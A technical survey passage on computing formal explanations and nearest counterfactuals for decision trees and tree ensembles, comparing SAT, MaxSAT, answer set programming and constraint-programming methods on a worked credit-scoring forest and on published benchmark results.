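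The smallest reason can also be computed in practice, and Audemard and colleagues do so with a MaxSAT solver. The hard clauses require the reason to include at least one feature from each contrastive set, and the soft clauses penalise each feature it includes. The solver usually finished quickly, but the simple loop often found a reason of the same size. The median size was the same for both methods in 11 of the 12 data sets reported in detail.

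The objection is stronger for oblique trees, which REASONX also accepts but Izza and colleagues do not cover. Checking whether a leaf of an oblique tree is reachable means solving a set of linear inequalities, which still takes polynomial time if all features are continuous. With whole-number features it becomes an integer problem, which is NP-hard in general, so even one sufficient reason can be hard to find.

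### Reasons that hold for most cases

A sufficient reason must hold for every possible combination of the other features, however unusual, which can make it long. A probabilistic version allows some exceptions. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues study trees with yes-or-no features. A completion of a set of feature values fills in all the remaining features, and the set is a δ-sufficient reason if at least a share δ of its completions get the same class. An ordinary sufficient reason has δ = 1. In one example with three features, the first and third together guarantee the class, while the first alone preserves it in 3/4 of the completions. A person who accepts δ = 0.75 therefore gets an explanation with one feature instead of two.

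Allowing exceptions makes the problem much harder because keeping more features can then lower the share. Another example by Arenas and colleagues shows how the simple loop fails.

| Features kept | Share of completions with the same class |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| None | 5/8 |

Suppose δ = 5/8. Removing any one feature lowers the share to 1/2, so the loop puts each one back and returns all three. But the empty set also meets the requirement, since at least 5/8 of all instances get this class. To be sure a set is minimal, an algorithm may have to consider removing many features at once.

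Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard for every fixed δ above 0 and up to 1. If δ is part of the input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a minimal one unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. They leave open whether the result for minimal reasons also holds when δ is fixed.

The simple loop does work for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a positive prediction into a negative one. Many credit rules should behave this way, but a learned tree may not, as with the narrow band of capital gains in the Adult tree.

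Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty also disappears when the question is about the whole model. They average the share over all instances and look for a minimal set of features that keeps this average at δ or more. Knowing an additional feature can lower the share for one instance but never lowers the average, so a minimal set for a decision tree can be found in polynomial time. This set shows which features the tree needs overall, which is of limited use to an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

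### Why δ is not confidence

Both δ and a minimum confidence set a limit between 0 and 1 on an explanation, but δ concerns the tree's own predictions, like the precision of a rule in Anchors, while a minimum confidence concerns the recorded decisions. The credit tree shows the difference if we use the 500 training cases for both.

| Conditions kept | Share that the tree refuses | Share that officers refused |
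|---|---|---|
| income ≤ 40 and debt > 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| income ≤ 40 | 1 | 0.867 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Dropping the debt condition doesn't change the first share but lowers the second. The shorter rule therefore meets the requirement of δ = 1 but falls below a minimum confidence of 0.9.

The first share also depends on how we weight the possible cases. When we keep no conditions, the tree refuses 60% of applicants if we use the training cases, but only 20% if we count all incomes from 0 to 200 equally. Arenas and colleagues give every completion equal weight, even combinations that hardly ever occur. Bassan and colleagues also allow weights taken from a data set, but they show that finding a minimal reason for a single instance remains hard.

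### The case for keeping the full path

State and colleagues have two further objections to sufficient reasons, both about what a user can do with the answer. One is that minimality is not preserved when users combine queries. Suppose a user has the reason income ≤ 40 and then restricts the next query to applicants with incomes below 30. The restriction already implies the reason, so the reason is no longer minimal. This problem does not arise for path rules, which are not required to be minimal.

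However, the shorter rule is still correct after the restriction, so a tool could run the loop again on the final answer. A query language can also include minimality. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) defines a language in which a user can ask for a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, and can combine this with other requirements. For decision trees and a fixed query, checking a proposed explanation takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, and computing one takes a polynomial number. This answers the objection in principle, but only for yes-or-no features. The language does not cover linear constraints, which are the main strength of REASONX.

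The other objection, that sufficient reasons do not fit under-specified instances, holds only when the known values do not fix the class. If we know only that an applicant has a debt of 25, there is no single prediction to give a reason for. But for an applicant with an income of 35 and an unknown debt, income is a sufficient reason for the refusal.

The two approaches can also work together, because Izza and colleagues' loop needs only a path, not a complete instance. For the applicant with a debt of 25, REASONX finds the paths to leaves B and D. The loop shortens the first to income ≤ 40 and the second to income > 40, which shows that the known debt affects neither prediction. The confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 still apply only to the full paths, so a tool that shows the shorter rules should keep the paths as well.

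## How can solvers find the rules behind the decision of a whole ensemble?

An applicant follows one path in every tree of an ensemble, and a path that explains its own tree's vote may not explain the decision. Our applicant, with an income of 35 and a debt of 25, follows these paths in the forest of three trees:

| Tree | Path | Score for "grant" | Does the path guarantee that the forest refuses? |
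|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | income ≤ 40 | 0.2 | Yes |
| T2 | debt > 20 | 0.3 | No, income 60 with debt 25 gets the loan |
| T3 | income ≤ 50 | 0.4 | No, income 45 with debt 15 gets the loan |

The income of 35 alone guarantees the refusal, but we can only find this out by looking at all three trees. T1's low score of 0.2 isn't enough, because if the other trees gave their highest scores, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean would be 0.6 and the forest would grant the loan. However, an income of at most 40 also fixes T3's score at 0.4, so the mean can't exceed (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.43.

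Some researchers have used solvers to select the best-looking rules from the trees, and others have used them to prove which features determine the ensemble's decision.

### Selecting rules from the trees

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, select rules with answer set programming. They turn every path into a candidate rule and measure it on the training data. The measures include support (the same as coverage), accuracy, precision and the number of conditions. Precision here compares a rule with the recorded classes, so it corresponds to confidence. The program stores the results as facts, with percentages rounded to whole numbers. With shorter names, its core looks like this:

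```
1 { chosen(R) : predicts(R,K), valid(R) } 5 :- class(K).
valid(R)   :- rule(R), not invalid(R).
invalid(R) :- support(R,S), S < 5.
#maximize { A,R : chosen(R), accuracy(R,A) }.
#minimize { L,R : chosen(R), size(R,L) }.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". For each class, the solver chooses between one and five valid rules. A rule is valid unless it meets an exclusion criterion, which here is support below 5%. Among the permitted selections, the solver looks for high accuracy and few conditions. Users can add other criteria, such as excluding a rule if another is at least as good in both accuracy and support and better in one of them.

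Adding the line `invalid(R) :- precision(R,P), P < 80` sets a minimum confidence of 0.8. Takemura and Inoue used far looser thresholds. To describe a whole model, they excluded rules with more than ten conditions, an error rate above 70%, or a precision, recall or support below 2%. (Recall is the share of a class's cases that the rule covers.) To explain single decisions, they dropped these thresholds to avoid losing relevant rules. If a threshold excludes every rule for a class, the program has no answer because it requires at least one.

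For a single decision, the candidate rules come only from the paths that the instance follows, at most one per tree. The method then gives each rule the class that the ensemble predicted, even if the tree favoured another class. For example, the forest refuses an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 25, although T1 favours a loan. One candidate is therefore "if income > 40, refuse", even though the forest grants a loan to everyone with an income above 50.

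A tree that agrees with the forest can also give a misleading rule. For our applicant, the rule with income ≤ 50 has at least as much support as the one with income ≤ 40, because it covers everyone the second rule covers. But it also covers the applicant with income 45 and debt 15, who gets the loan.

### How well the selected rules match the model

Takemura and Inoue tested the method on 14 data sets, with single trees, random forests and boosted trees from LightGBM. They needed only one or two rules on average to describe a whole random forest, chosen from about 1,000 to 23,000 candidates. On the Adult data, these rules agreed with the forest in 87% of held-out cases, but they identified only 33% of the people for whom the forest predicted a high income. RuleFit, which combines rules from a forest in a weighted sum, identified 96%, but its model had 358 terms.

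For single decisions, they compared the selected rules with Anchors and with PyXAI, a library for explaining tree-based models (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, *PyXAI*). PyXAI computes sufficient reasons with SAT solvers but did not yet support LightGBM. The table gives the averages for the Adult data. Precision means agreement with the model, as in Anchors.

| Model | Method | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
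|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Rule selection | 6.37 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Random forest | Anchors | 3.07 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | PyXAI, sufficient reasons | 18.80 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| LightGBM | Rule selection | 4.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| LightGBM | Anchors | 93.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 27.92 |

On the random forest, Anchors found shorter, more precise and more widely applicable rules than rule selection did, but took much longer. On LightGBM, the Anchors rules were too long to be readable and covered almost nobody, while the selected rules covered most people but were less precise. Rule selection and PyXAI both ran without simplification, so their counts include conditions that other conditions already imply.

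Across the 14 data sets, the average precision of the rules selected from random forests ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. Takemura and Inoue call their method heuristic because it is meant to mimic the model rather than give formally correct explanations. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) wrote in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* that these explanations lack the logical guarantees of their newer approach. The 2024 program contains facts about how each rule performs on data, but nothing about how the trees' outputs combine. Its solver can prove that no other permitted selection has better measures, but this doesn't prove that the rules are true of the forest.

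### Proving what fixes the vote

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses a SAT solver to check whether a set of feature values is sufficient for a forest's decision. The solver looks for a counterexample, an instance that shares those values but gets a different class. The hard clauses describe the trees and require a different class to win the vote. Each feature value of the original instance is a soft clause, which the search may drop. If the remaining clauses contradict one another, no counterexample exists and the kept values fix the decision. A minimal set of values that still causes the contradiction is a sufficient reason.

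SAT variables can only be true or false, but the encoding doesn't need exact numbers. The credit forest compares income only with 40 and 50, so three variables are enough, one for each interval: up to 40, from 40 to 50, and above 50. Each path becomes an implication, such as "if income is up to 40, T1 votes to refuse". A counting constraint then requires at least two votes for the loan. For our applicant, the search could go as follows:

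| Values kept | Can two trees vote for the loan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | No, all three refuse | The two values are sufficient |
| Income | No, T1 and T3 still refuse | Debt stays out |
| None | Yes, for example with income 60 | Income goes back in |

This is the same loop as for a single tree, except that it calls a solver instead of walking down the tree. These calls can take a long time. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that deciding whether a given set is a sufficient reason for a forest is complete for D^P, the class of problems that require a "yes" to one NP question and a "no" to another. A polynomial-time method is therefore unlikely to exist.

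Solvers can still handle typical forests. Izza and Marques-Silva trained forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, on 32 data sets. The average time to explain an instance was below one second on all but three data sets. On one of those three, which has ten classes, the average was 2.78 seconds and the slowest instance took 14.64 seconds. Anchors was slower on more than 96% of the instances and took about 14 times as long on average.

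The proofs apply to hard voting. Scikit-learn uses soft voting for its forests, so Izza and Marques-Silva changed it to count votes. A reason proved for one voting scheme need not hold for the other. This difference might explain why PyXAI's sufficient reasons had a precision of 0.99 on the Adult forest, when a true sufficient reason always has a precision of 1, but Takemura and Inoue do not give a cause.

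### Majority reasons

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reason that is easier to compute. A majority reason is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the votes of more than half of the trees, with each tree checked separately. Checking one tree is quick, so the same loop finds a majority reason in polynomial time without a solver. Our applicant's income is a majority reason because it fixes the votes of T1 and T3.

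A majority reason always guarantees the forest's class, but it can contain features that the decision doesn't need. Audemard and colleagues show this with a forest of three trees that recognises Cattleya orchids. For an orchid with all four of the features that the trees test, fragrant flowers and sympodial growth are sufficient. Yet every majority reason has three features. With only those two fixed, at least two trees always vote "yes", but not always the same two. (The paper's introduction states that every sufficient reason is a majority reason, which this example contradicts.)

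In the experiments, the majority reasons were usually slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons, even though every majority reason contains a sufficient reason. This is probably because each majority reason was the shortest result from 50 random orders of dropping features, while only one sufficient reason was computed for comparison.

Finding the shortest reason is much harder. With a limit of 600 seconds per instance, Audemard and colleagues found a shortest sufficient reason for only 10 instances, all from one of their 15 data sets. For shortest majority reasons, they use a MaxSAT solver. The hard clauses require the kept features to fix more than half of the votes, and the soft clauses favor dropping as many features as possible. The solver also timed out on a digit-recognition task with 5,000 features and 85 trees. But it can return the best reason found so far, which after 10 seconds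 was already significantly shorter than the sufficient reason.

### When trees add up scores

In a boosted ensemble for two classes, each tree contributes a positive or negative score, and the sign of the total determines the class. One tree with a large score can outweigh several others, so counting votes isn't enough. Takemura and colleagues use tree-specific reasons, which Audemard and others introduced in 2023. For a given set of fixed conditions, they take the worst score that each tree could still produce for the original prediction. If the sum of these scores has the same sign as the original total, the conditions guarantee that prediction. A tree-specific reason is a minimal set of conditions that passes this test.

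In their example with three trees, fixing two conditions is enough to guarantee a positive total:

| Tree | Instance's score | Worst score with nothing fixed | Worst score with both conditions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | −500 | −500 |
| 2 | 500 | −400 | 300 |
| 3 | 400 | −200 | 400 |
| Total | 1,500 | −1,100 | 200 |

If only one of the conditions were fixed, the worst total would be −400 or −500, depending on which one. The condition that matters in tree 2 is on a branch that the instance could reach only if other features changed, and fixing it makes the leaf with −400 unreachable. Anyone who read only the instance's own paths would miss this condition.

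Adding up the worst scores from each tree can be too cautious, because there may be no applicant who gets all of them. Suppose we add a fourth tree to the credit forest, with a score of 0.3 for a debt of at most 20 and 0.9 for a higher debt. An income of 35 still guarantees refusal, since the mean score for "grant" is 0.40 with a low debt and 0.45 with a high one. But T2 gives its highest score for a low debt, and the new tree gives its highest for a high debt. Adding both gives a mean of 0.55, so the tree-specific reason, though valid, includes a condition on debt that isn't needed.

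*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) uses logic to explain a model's confidence, since a sufficient reason guarantees only the class. For boosted trees, the logical formulas include arithmetic, and a variable for each tree's output takes the value of the leaf reached. In the original credit forest, if we keep only our applicant's income, the mean score for "refuse" is 0.57 with a debt of at most 20 and 0.70 with a higher one. Both scores mean refusal, but a user who wants a guaranteed score of at least 0.6 has to keep the debt too. The guarantee is about the model's own score, which may differ from the share of similar applicants that officers refused.

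### An answer set program, line by line

Takemura and colleagues also use answer set programming to find contrastive sets, the minimal changes that flip a forest's decision. Their program treats each test in the forest, such as income ≤ 40, as a switch that the solver can flip. With shorter names and without the final line, which controls the printout, it reads:

```
 1  { flip(L) : node(T,X,L,B) }.
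 2  now(T,X,L,0) :- flip(L), node(T,X,L,1).
 3  now(T,X,L,1) :- flip(L), node(T,X,L,0).
 4  now(T,X,L,B) :- node(T,X,L,B), not flip(L).
 5  reach(T,Y) :- now(T,0,L,1), left(T,0,Y).
 6  reach(T,Y) :- now(T,0,L,0), right(T,0,Y).
 7  reach(T,Y) :- reach(T,X), now(T,X,L,1), left(T,X,Y).
 8  reach(T,Y) :- reach(T,X), now(T,X,L,0), right(T,X,Y).
 9  vote(T,C) :- reach(T,X), leaf(T,X,C).
10  against(T) :- vote(T,C), forest(F), C != F.
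11  changed :- N = #count{ T : against(T) }, limit(H), N > H.
12  :- not changed.
13  #heuristic flip(L). [1,false]
```

A separate list of facts describes the forest and the instance. The fact `node(T,X,L,B)` means that node X of tree T contains test L, and B is the test's result for the instance (1 for true, 0 for false). Node 0 is the root of each tree, and a true result leads to the left child.

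| Lines | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Allow the solver to flip any selection of tests |
| 2–4 | Reverse the results of the flipped tests and keep all others |
| 5–6 | Take the first step down from the top of each tree |
| 7–8 | Continue from node to node according to the new results |
| 9 | Record the class at the leaf reached as the tree's vote |
| 10 | Mark each tree that votes against the forest's original class |
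| 11 | Register a changed decision if more than H trees are marked |
| 12 | Reject every selection that leaves the decision unchanged |
| 13 | Make the solver try "not flipped" first, so that it finds a minimal set |

In the credit forest, H is 1 because it takes two of the three votes to change the decision. Test 1 is income ≤ 40, test 2 is debt ≤ 20 and test 3 is income ≤ 50. All three trees refuse our applicant, and each contains one test, so flipping any two tests changes the decision.

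| Flipped tests | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Income above 50, debt unchanged |
| 1 and 2 | Income above 40 and up to 50, debt at most 20 |
| 2 and 3 | Debt at most 20, and an income both at most 40 and above 50 |

The last result is impossible. The printed program allows it because it does not link tests on the same feature. Adding the line `:- flip(3), not flip(1)` would exclude this case. An example by Takemura and colleagues has a similar gap: their majority reason contains the conditions x1 ≤ 2, x2 ≤ 3 and x1 ≤ 3, but the first implies the last. The intervals that Izza and Marques-Silva use prevent such problems.

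Flipping tests can also give answers that changing features does not. Changing income alone is enough to get our applicant the loan, so income is the only contrastive set of features. But when we flip tests, a moderate income combined with a low debt is a separate minimal answer, which could be useful to an applicant who cannot earn more than 50.

### Answer set programming against PyXAI

Takemura and colleagues compared their programs with PyXAI on 20 data sets, with 100 test instances from each. The ensembles had 100 trees with a depth of at most 6, and each tool had 100 seconds per instance. The table shows the share of instances for which each tool finished.

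| Task | Model | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | Random forest | 100.0% | 57.7% |
| One majority reason | Random forest | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| All majority reasons | Random forest | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| One contrastive set | Random forest | 60.8% | 100.0% |
| All contrastive sets | Random forest | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| One tree-specific reason | Boosted trees | 100.0% | 20.8% |

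On single trees, both tools always finished, even when they had to list every sufficient reason or contrastive set. With forests, a person can usually get one proven reason for a decision, but neither tool could list all the contrastive sets for even half of the instances.

Answer set programming did better at finding one contrastive set and at listing all majority reasons, though 6.4% is still very low. Takemura and colleagues name two bottlenecks. The first is memory use, which can grow exponentially because the solver replaces the program's variables with all possible combinations of values before the search begins. The second is that computing sufficient reasons for forests requires two different solvers, one after the other.

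The average number of explanations per instance covers only the instances that each tool completed, and the two tools may have completed different ones. On the breast cancer data, answer set programming found an average of about 48,203 majority reasons and PyXAI found 27.7, but this difference doesn't show that PyXAI missed any. For contrastive sets, answer set programming completed at least one instance on eight data sets, and on seven of these the average set had exactly one test. It probably finished mainly where the vote was so close that flipping one test was enough.

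The choice between the tools also depends on whether the software is reliable. PyXAI's release page, *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers in Python*, describes the tool's explanations as correct. It also links to a discussion of a 2025 paper, *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, which uses PyXAI as its case study. Code can contain mistakes even when the encoding it implements has been proved correct. Users can test a sufficient reason by keeping its feature values fixed, changing the other features at random and running the model. Any change in the predicted class refutes the reason, although finding none does not prove it.

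### Merging the trees into one

A forest can also become a single tree that makes exactly the same decisions. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), a study of how hard various explanation problems are, uses this conversion for majority-vote ensembles, because those problems are easier on a single tree. The credit forest merges into a tree with four leaves, which are the same under hard and soft voting:

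| Conditions | Class |
|---|---|
| income ≤ 40 | refuse |
| 40 < income ≤ 50 and debt ≤ 20 | grant |
| 40 < income ≤ 50 and debt > 20 | refuse |
| income > 50 | grant |

State and colleagues apply REASONX to ensembles through surrogate trees. If the forest's trees were merged into one tree instead, REASONX's answers would hold exactly for the forest, including answers about applicants with missing information. The merged tree's leaves have no confidence values, so using a minimum-confidence threshold would first require running the training cases through the tree and counting the classes in each leaf.

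Merging the trees into one can produce a tree that is too large, because in the worst case it needs a leaf for every combination of leaves in the original trees. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) explores logical circuits as another way to represent a whole forest.

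## How are nearest counterfactuals found in a tree ensemble?

In a single tree, a program can find the nearest counterfactual by checking each leaf with the desired class. This fails in a forest, because no single leaf determines the decision. The table shows what happens if our applicant, with an income of 35 and a debt of 25, moves to the nearest point in each tree's more favourable leaf. As before, a value just past a boundary is treated as lying on it.

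| Tree | Nearest point in the favourable leaf | L1 distance | Forest's mean score for "grant" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | income 40, debt 25 | 5 | 0.500 | refuse |
| T2 | income 35, debt 20 | 5 | 0.433 | refuse |
| T3 | income 50, debt 25 | 15 | 0.667 | grant |

When leaves are tried one at a time, only T3's gets the applicant a loan, at a distance of 15. An income just above 40 with a debt of 20 also gets the loan, with a mean score of 0.633, and is only 10 away. The one-leaf search misses this point because the loan there depends on the favourable leaves of both T1 and T2. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, make the same criticism of Feature Tweaking. Feature Tweaking looks for alternative paths in individual trees, so its answers can be farther away than necessary or fail to change the forest's decision.

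The search must therefore choose one leaf from every tree, and the chosen leaves must be consistent with each other. Otherwise, the program could report a loan for an impossible applicant, whose income is at most 40 in T1 and above 50 in T3. Each additional tree multiplies the number of combinations, and the problem is NP-hard for forests.

### The forest as a constraint program

CPCF, the constraint programming model of Khouna and colleagues, handles both difficulties with two kinds of variables. For each numerical feature f, the thresholds in the forest divide the range of values into intervals numbered from 0, and x(f) is the number of the interval that contains the counterfactual's value. The variable z(t,ℓ) is 1 if the counterfactual falls in leaf ℓ of tree t, and 0 otherwise.

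```
minimise     sum over all features f of  α(f) × δ(f, x(f))

one leaf     exactly one z(t,ℓ) is 1                      for each tree t
paths        z(t,ℓ) = 1  implies  x(f) ≤ m(τ)             if the path to ℓ contains f ≤ τ
             z(t,ℓ) = 1  implies  x(f) ≥ m(τ) + 1         if the path to ℓ contains f > τ
scores       s(y) = b(y) + sum of w(t) × p(t,ℓ,y) × z(t,ℓ)   over all trees and leaves
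class        s(y*) ≥ s(y) + ε                             for each class y other than y*
```

Here m(τ) is the number of the interval that ends at the threshold τ. The paper defines it as the threshold's position in a list that starts with the feature's lower bound, which makes m(τ) one too high. In the score formula, p(t,ℓ,y) is the score that leaf ℓ of tree t gives to class y, w(t) is the tree's weight, and b(y) is a constant for the class. The desired class is y*, and ε is a small margin. In the cost, δ is the distance from the applicant's value to the chosen interval, and the user sets α(f) according to how hard the feature is to change.

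CPCF keeps binary features as 0 or 1 and, like REASONX, splits categorical features into 0-or-1 variables. A path that tests one of these variables fixes its value.

The model for the credit forest and our applicant fits in a few lines. The variables low1 and high1 stand for T1's two leaves, where low1 is the leaf for lower values of the feature. The variables for the other trees follow the same pattern.

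```
income interval I:  0 = up to 40,  1 = from 40 to 50,  2 = above 50     cost 0, 5, 15
debt interval D:    0 = up to 20,  1 = above 20                         cost 5, 0

exactly one of low1 and high1, of low2 and high2, of low3 and high3

low1 implies I ≤ 0      high1 implies I ≥ 1
low2 implies D ≤ 0      high2 implies D ≥ 1
low3 implies I ≤ 1      high3 implies I ≥ 2

grant  = 0.2 low1 + 0.8 high1 + 0.7 low2 + 0.3 high2 + 0.4 low3 + 0.9 high3
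refuse = 3 − grant
grant ≥ refuse + ε
```

A constraint programming solver eliminates many values before it tries any. If I = 0, the leaves high1 and high3 are impossible, and the total for "grant" is at most 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.3. A loan requires more than 1.5, so the solver removes interval 0. T1 must then contribute 0.8, and every remaining answer costs at least 5. The rule that exactly one leaf is selected in each tree helps with such deductions, because excluding all but one of a tree's leaves determines that tree's score.

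In this example, an income between 40 and 50 with a debt above 20 gives a mean score of exactly 0.5, which the forest classifies as a refusal. Without the margin ε, the solver would count the tie as an approval and return a point in this region, at a distance of 5. Khouna and colleagues use a margin of 10⁻⁷. Their solver works only with whole numbers, so they multiply the scores by a billion and round them. Running the forest on the returned point is a quick way to check that rounding has not caused a mistake.

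### Why intervals lose nothing

Replacing an exact income with an interval discards no information that affects the forest's output. Incomes of 42 and 48 pass and fail the same tests because no tree has a threshold between them, so they lead to the same leaves and get the same scores.

The distance depends on the exact value, but the best value in each interval is the one closest to the applicant's own, as in the box of a single leaf. Moving each feature of a counterfactual to the best value in its interval keeps the prediction the same and doesn't increase any feature's distance, so a search over intervals always includes a nearest counterfactual. The solver also doesn't have to search for the exact point just past a boundary.

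The argument requires the cost to be a sum of per-feature costs, with no constraint linking the exact values of several features. Suppose again that each extra thousand of income adds two thousand of debt for course fees. The nearest counterfactual then has an income just above 50 and a debt of about 55, at a distance of 45. The interval costs would give 15 for the same pair of intervals, because they are computed as if the debt could stay at 25. Oblique splits cause a similar problem, since intervals for income and debt don't determine whether income − debt is above 20.

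### Six cells and a bound on the score

The three income intervals and two debt intervals of the credit forest form six cells. Listing them all here gives every answer at once, though a solver would not normally do so.

| Income | Debt | Scores of T1, T2 and T3 | Mean | Decision | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 40 | up to 20 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.433 | refuse | 5 |
| up to 40 | above 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.300 | refuse | 0 |
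| 40 to 50 | up to 20 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.633 | grant | 10 |
| 40 to 50 | above 20 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.500 | refuse | 5 |
| above 50 | up to 20 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.800 | grant | 20 |
| above 50 | above 20 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.667 | grant | 15 |

The nearest counterfactual in which the loan is approved is at distance 10 and has a mean score of 0.633, not far above the limit of 0.5. An applicant who wants a clearer decision can require a higher mean. A bound of 0.65 excludes the nearest cell and raises the distance to 15, and a bound of 0.75 raises it to 20. These results also depend on the distance measure. Under L∞, the distance is 15 for both bounds, because income has to rise by 15 in either case and debt changes by less.

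CPCF needs no new type of constraint to enforce a minimum confidence. If the mean scores of two classes add up to 1, a mean of at least q for "grant" is equivalent to a lead of at least 2q − 1 over "refuse", so a minimum of 0.65 requires a lead of at least 0.3. For boosted trees with two classes, the logistic function is usually used to convert the total score to a probability. A minimum probability of 0.8 then requires a total of at least ln 4, or about 1.39.

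This bound applies to the mean score across the trees, whereas the minimum-confidence threshold for a single tree removes individual leaves. If we required a score of at least 0.8 for "grant" at every leaf the counterfactual reaches, no counterfactual would remain, because T2's highest score is 0.7. But the mean reaches 0.8 with an income above 50 and a debt of at most 20, because T3's 0.9 offsets T2's 0.7.

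Filtering leaves is stricter than bounding the mean, because if every score is at least q, the mean is too, but the reverse doesn't hold. With q = 0.65, filtering leaves forces the applicant into the cell at distance 20, whereas bounding the mean allows the one at distance 15. Filtering also doesn't account for the main reason to use a forest, which is that uncertain trees can still be accurate together. Someone who wants a minimum certainty from an ensemble should therefore bound its combined score.

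Zhang, Quost and Masson (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests*, also constrain the combined output. Their forests can return several possible classes when uncertainty is high, and the search looks for a counterfactual that receives a single class. On the credit forest, if a score between 0.35 and 0.65 counted as undecided, the nearest cell would no longer qualify.

### Three other formulations

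MACE, OCEAN and a MaxSAT method search for the same nearest counterfactual as CPCF, but they describe the forest differently.

MACE turns the search into a series of yes-or-no questions. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, translate the model, the distance and the user's constraints into logical formulas. An SMT solver then checks whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance. For our applicant, the search might start with a range from 0 to 32:

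| Question | Answer | Where the smallest distance must be |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a counterfactual within 16? | Yes | Between 0 and 16 |
| Within 8? | No | Between 8 and 16 |
| Within 12? | Yes | Between 8 and 12 |

Each "yes" comes with a counterfactual, and each "no" proves that none exists within that distance. If the distances run from 0 to 1 and the user accepts an error of 0.001, ten questions are enough. MACE is the most general of the four methods because it can also explain neural networks and other models that can be written as simple programs.

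OCEAN, the method in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021), formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program. It models the path through each tree as one unit of flow that enters at the top and leaves through a leaf. At every level of a tree, a single binary variable determines whether the flow goes left or right. A forest of 100 trees with five levels each needs only 500 such variables, although it can have 3,200 leaves. The flow variables can be continuous because the other constraints force them to 0 or 1.

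OCEAN builds each numerical value from segments between thresholds and fills each segment before the next. If incomes run from 0 to 200, the formula for the credit forest is:

```
income = 40 × u0 + 10 × u1 + 150 × u2,   with  1 ≥ u0 ≥ u1 ≥ u2 ≥ 0
```

An income of 45 has u0 = 1, u1 = 0.5 and u2 = 0. If the flow goes right at the split "income ≤ 40", the model requires u0 = 1 and u1 at least slightly above 0. If the flow goes left at "income ≤ 50", the model requires u2 = 0. Since income is part of the model, OCEAN can include the link between income and course fees as an ordinary linear constraint. It can also handle oblique splits on numerical features.

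Raevskaya and Lehtonen published the MaxSAT method in 2025 for forests with hard voting. As Khouna and colleagues restate it, the hard clauses require consistent thresholds, exactly one leaf per tree and enough votes for the desired class. The soft clauses reproduce the distance exactly. For our applicant, there are three:

| Soft clause | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|
| income ≤ 40 | 5 |
| income ≤ 50 | 10 |
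| debt > 20 | 5 |

An income of 45 violates only the first clause and has a penalty of 5. An income above 50 violates both income clauses and has a penalty of 15, the same as in CPCF.

Khouna and colleagues extended the method to soft voting, so the user has to choose the voting scheme that the forest uses. The ocean software library implements this method, and its *Weighted MaxSAT Backend* documentation describes a setting that counts one vote per tree instead of comparing averaged class proportions.

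### Which solver is fastest?

Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with MACE and an earlier integer program on eight data sets, using forests of 100 trees with at most five levels. OCEAN took between 0.52 and 2.97 seconds on average. MACE took between 16 and 41 seconds on four data sets and exceeded the 900-second limit on the other four. OCEAN was faster than the earlier integer program partly because it describes the forest more compactly. On the Adult data, its constraints contained 18,330 nonzero terms, compared with 163,605 for the older model.

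On two data sets, MACE's counterfactuals were also about 10% and 20% farther away than the optimum. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows a fixed error in the distance. If the nearest counterfactual is very close, even a small fixed error is a large percentage of that distance.

In the broader CPCF study, Khouna and colleagues used ten data sets of 210 to 45,222 cases and three types of ensemble: random forests with hard voting, random forests with soft voting, and XGBoost. For each data set and setting, they explained 50 instances in each of five repetitions and allowed 900 seconds per counterfactual. The hard-voting forests had the same trees as the soft-voting ones, with each leaf's scores replaced by one vote. All times include building and solving the optimisation model.

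With the standard 100 trees and at most five levels, MaxSAT was fastest under hard voting, where a change of class depends only on the number of votes. Under soft voting and on XGBoost, MaxSAT's formulas became too large, and CPCF was fastest and proved optimality for almost every instance. On soft-voting forests, CPCF's median time on the Adult data was 4.62 seconds, compared with 10.31 for OCEAN. Across the ten data sets, OCEAN's median time was about 2 to 12 times CPCF's.

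Much of that gap comes from building the model. On solver time alone, CPCF and OCEAN performed very similarly, so an organisation that builds the model once and reuses it for many applicants might see little difference. Model-building time also explains part of the contrast with OCEAN's 2021 average of 1.22 seconds on the Adult data, since earlier studies typically reported only solver time. The 2026 study also used stricter numerical tolerances.

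One experiment varied the maximum depth from 3 to 8 with 100 trees, and another varied the number of trees from 10 to 500 with a depth of 5. In both, CPCF's time grew much more slowly than OCEAN's under soft voting and on XGBoost. Under hard voting, MaxSAT remained faster over most of the range, but CPCF scaled better with the number of trees.

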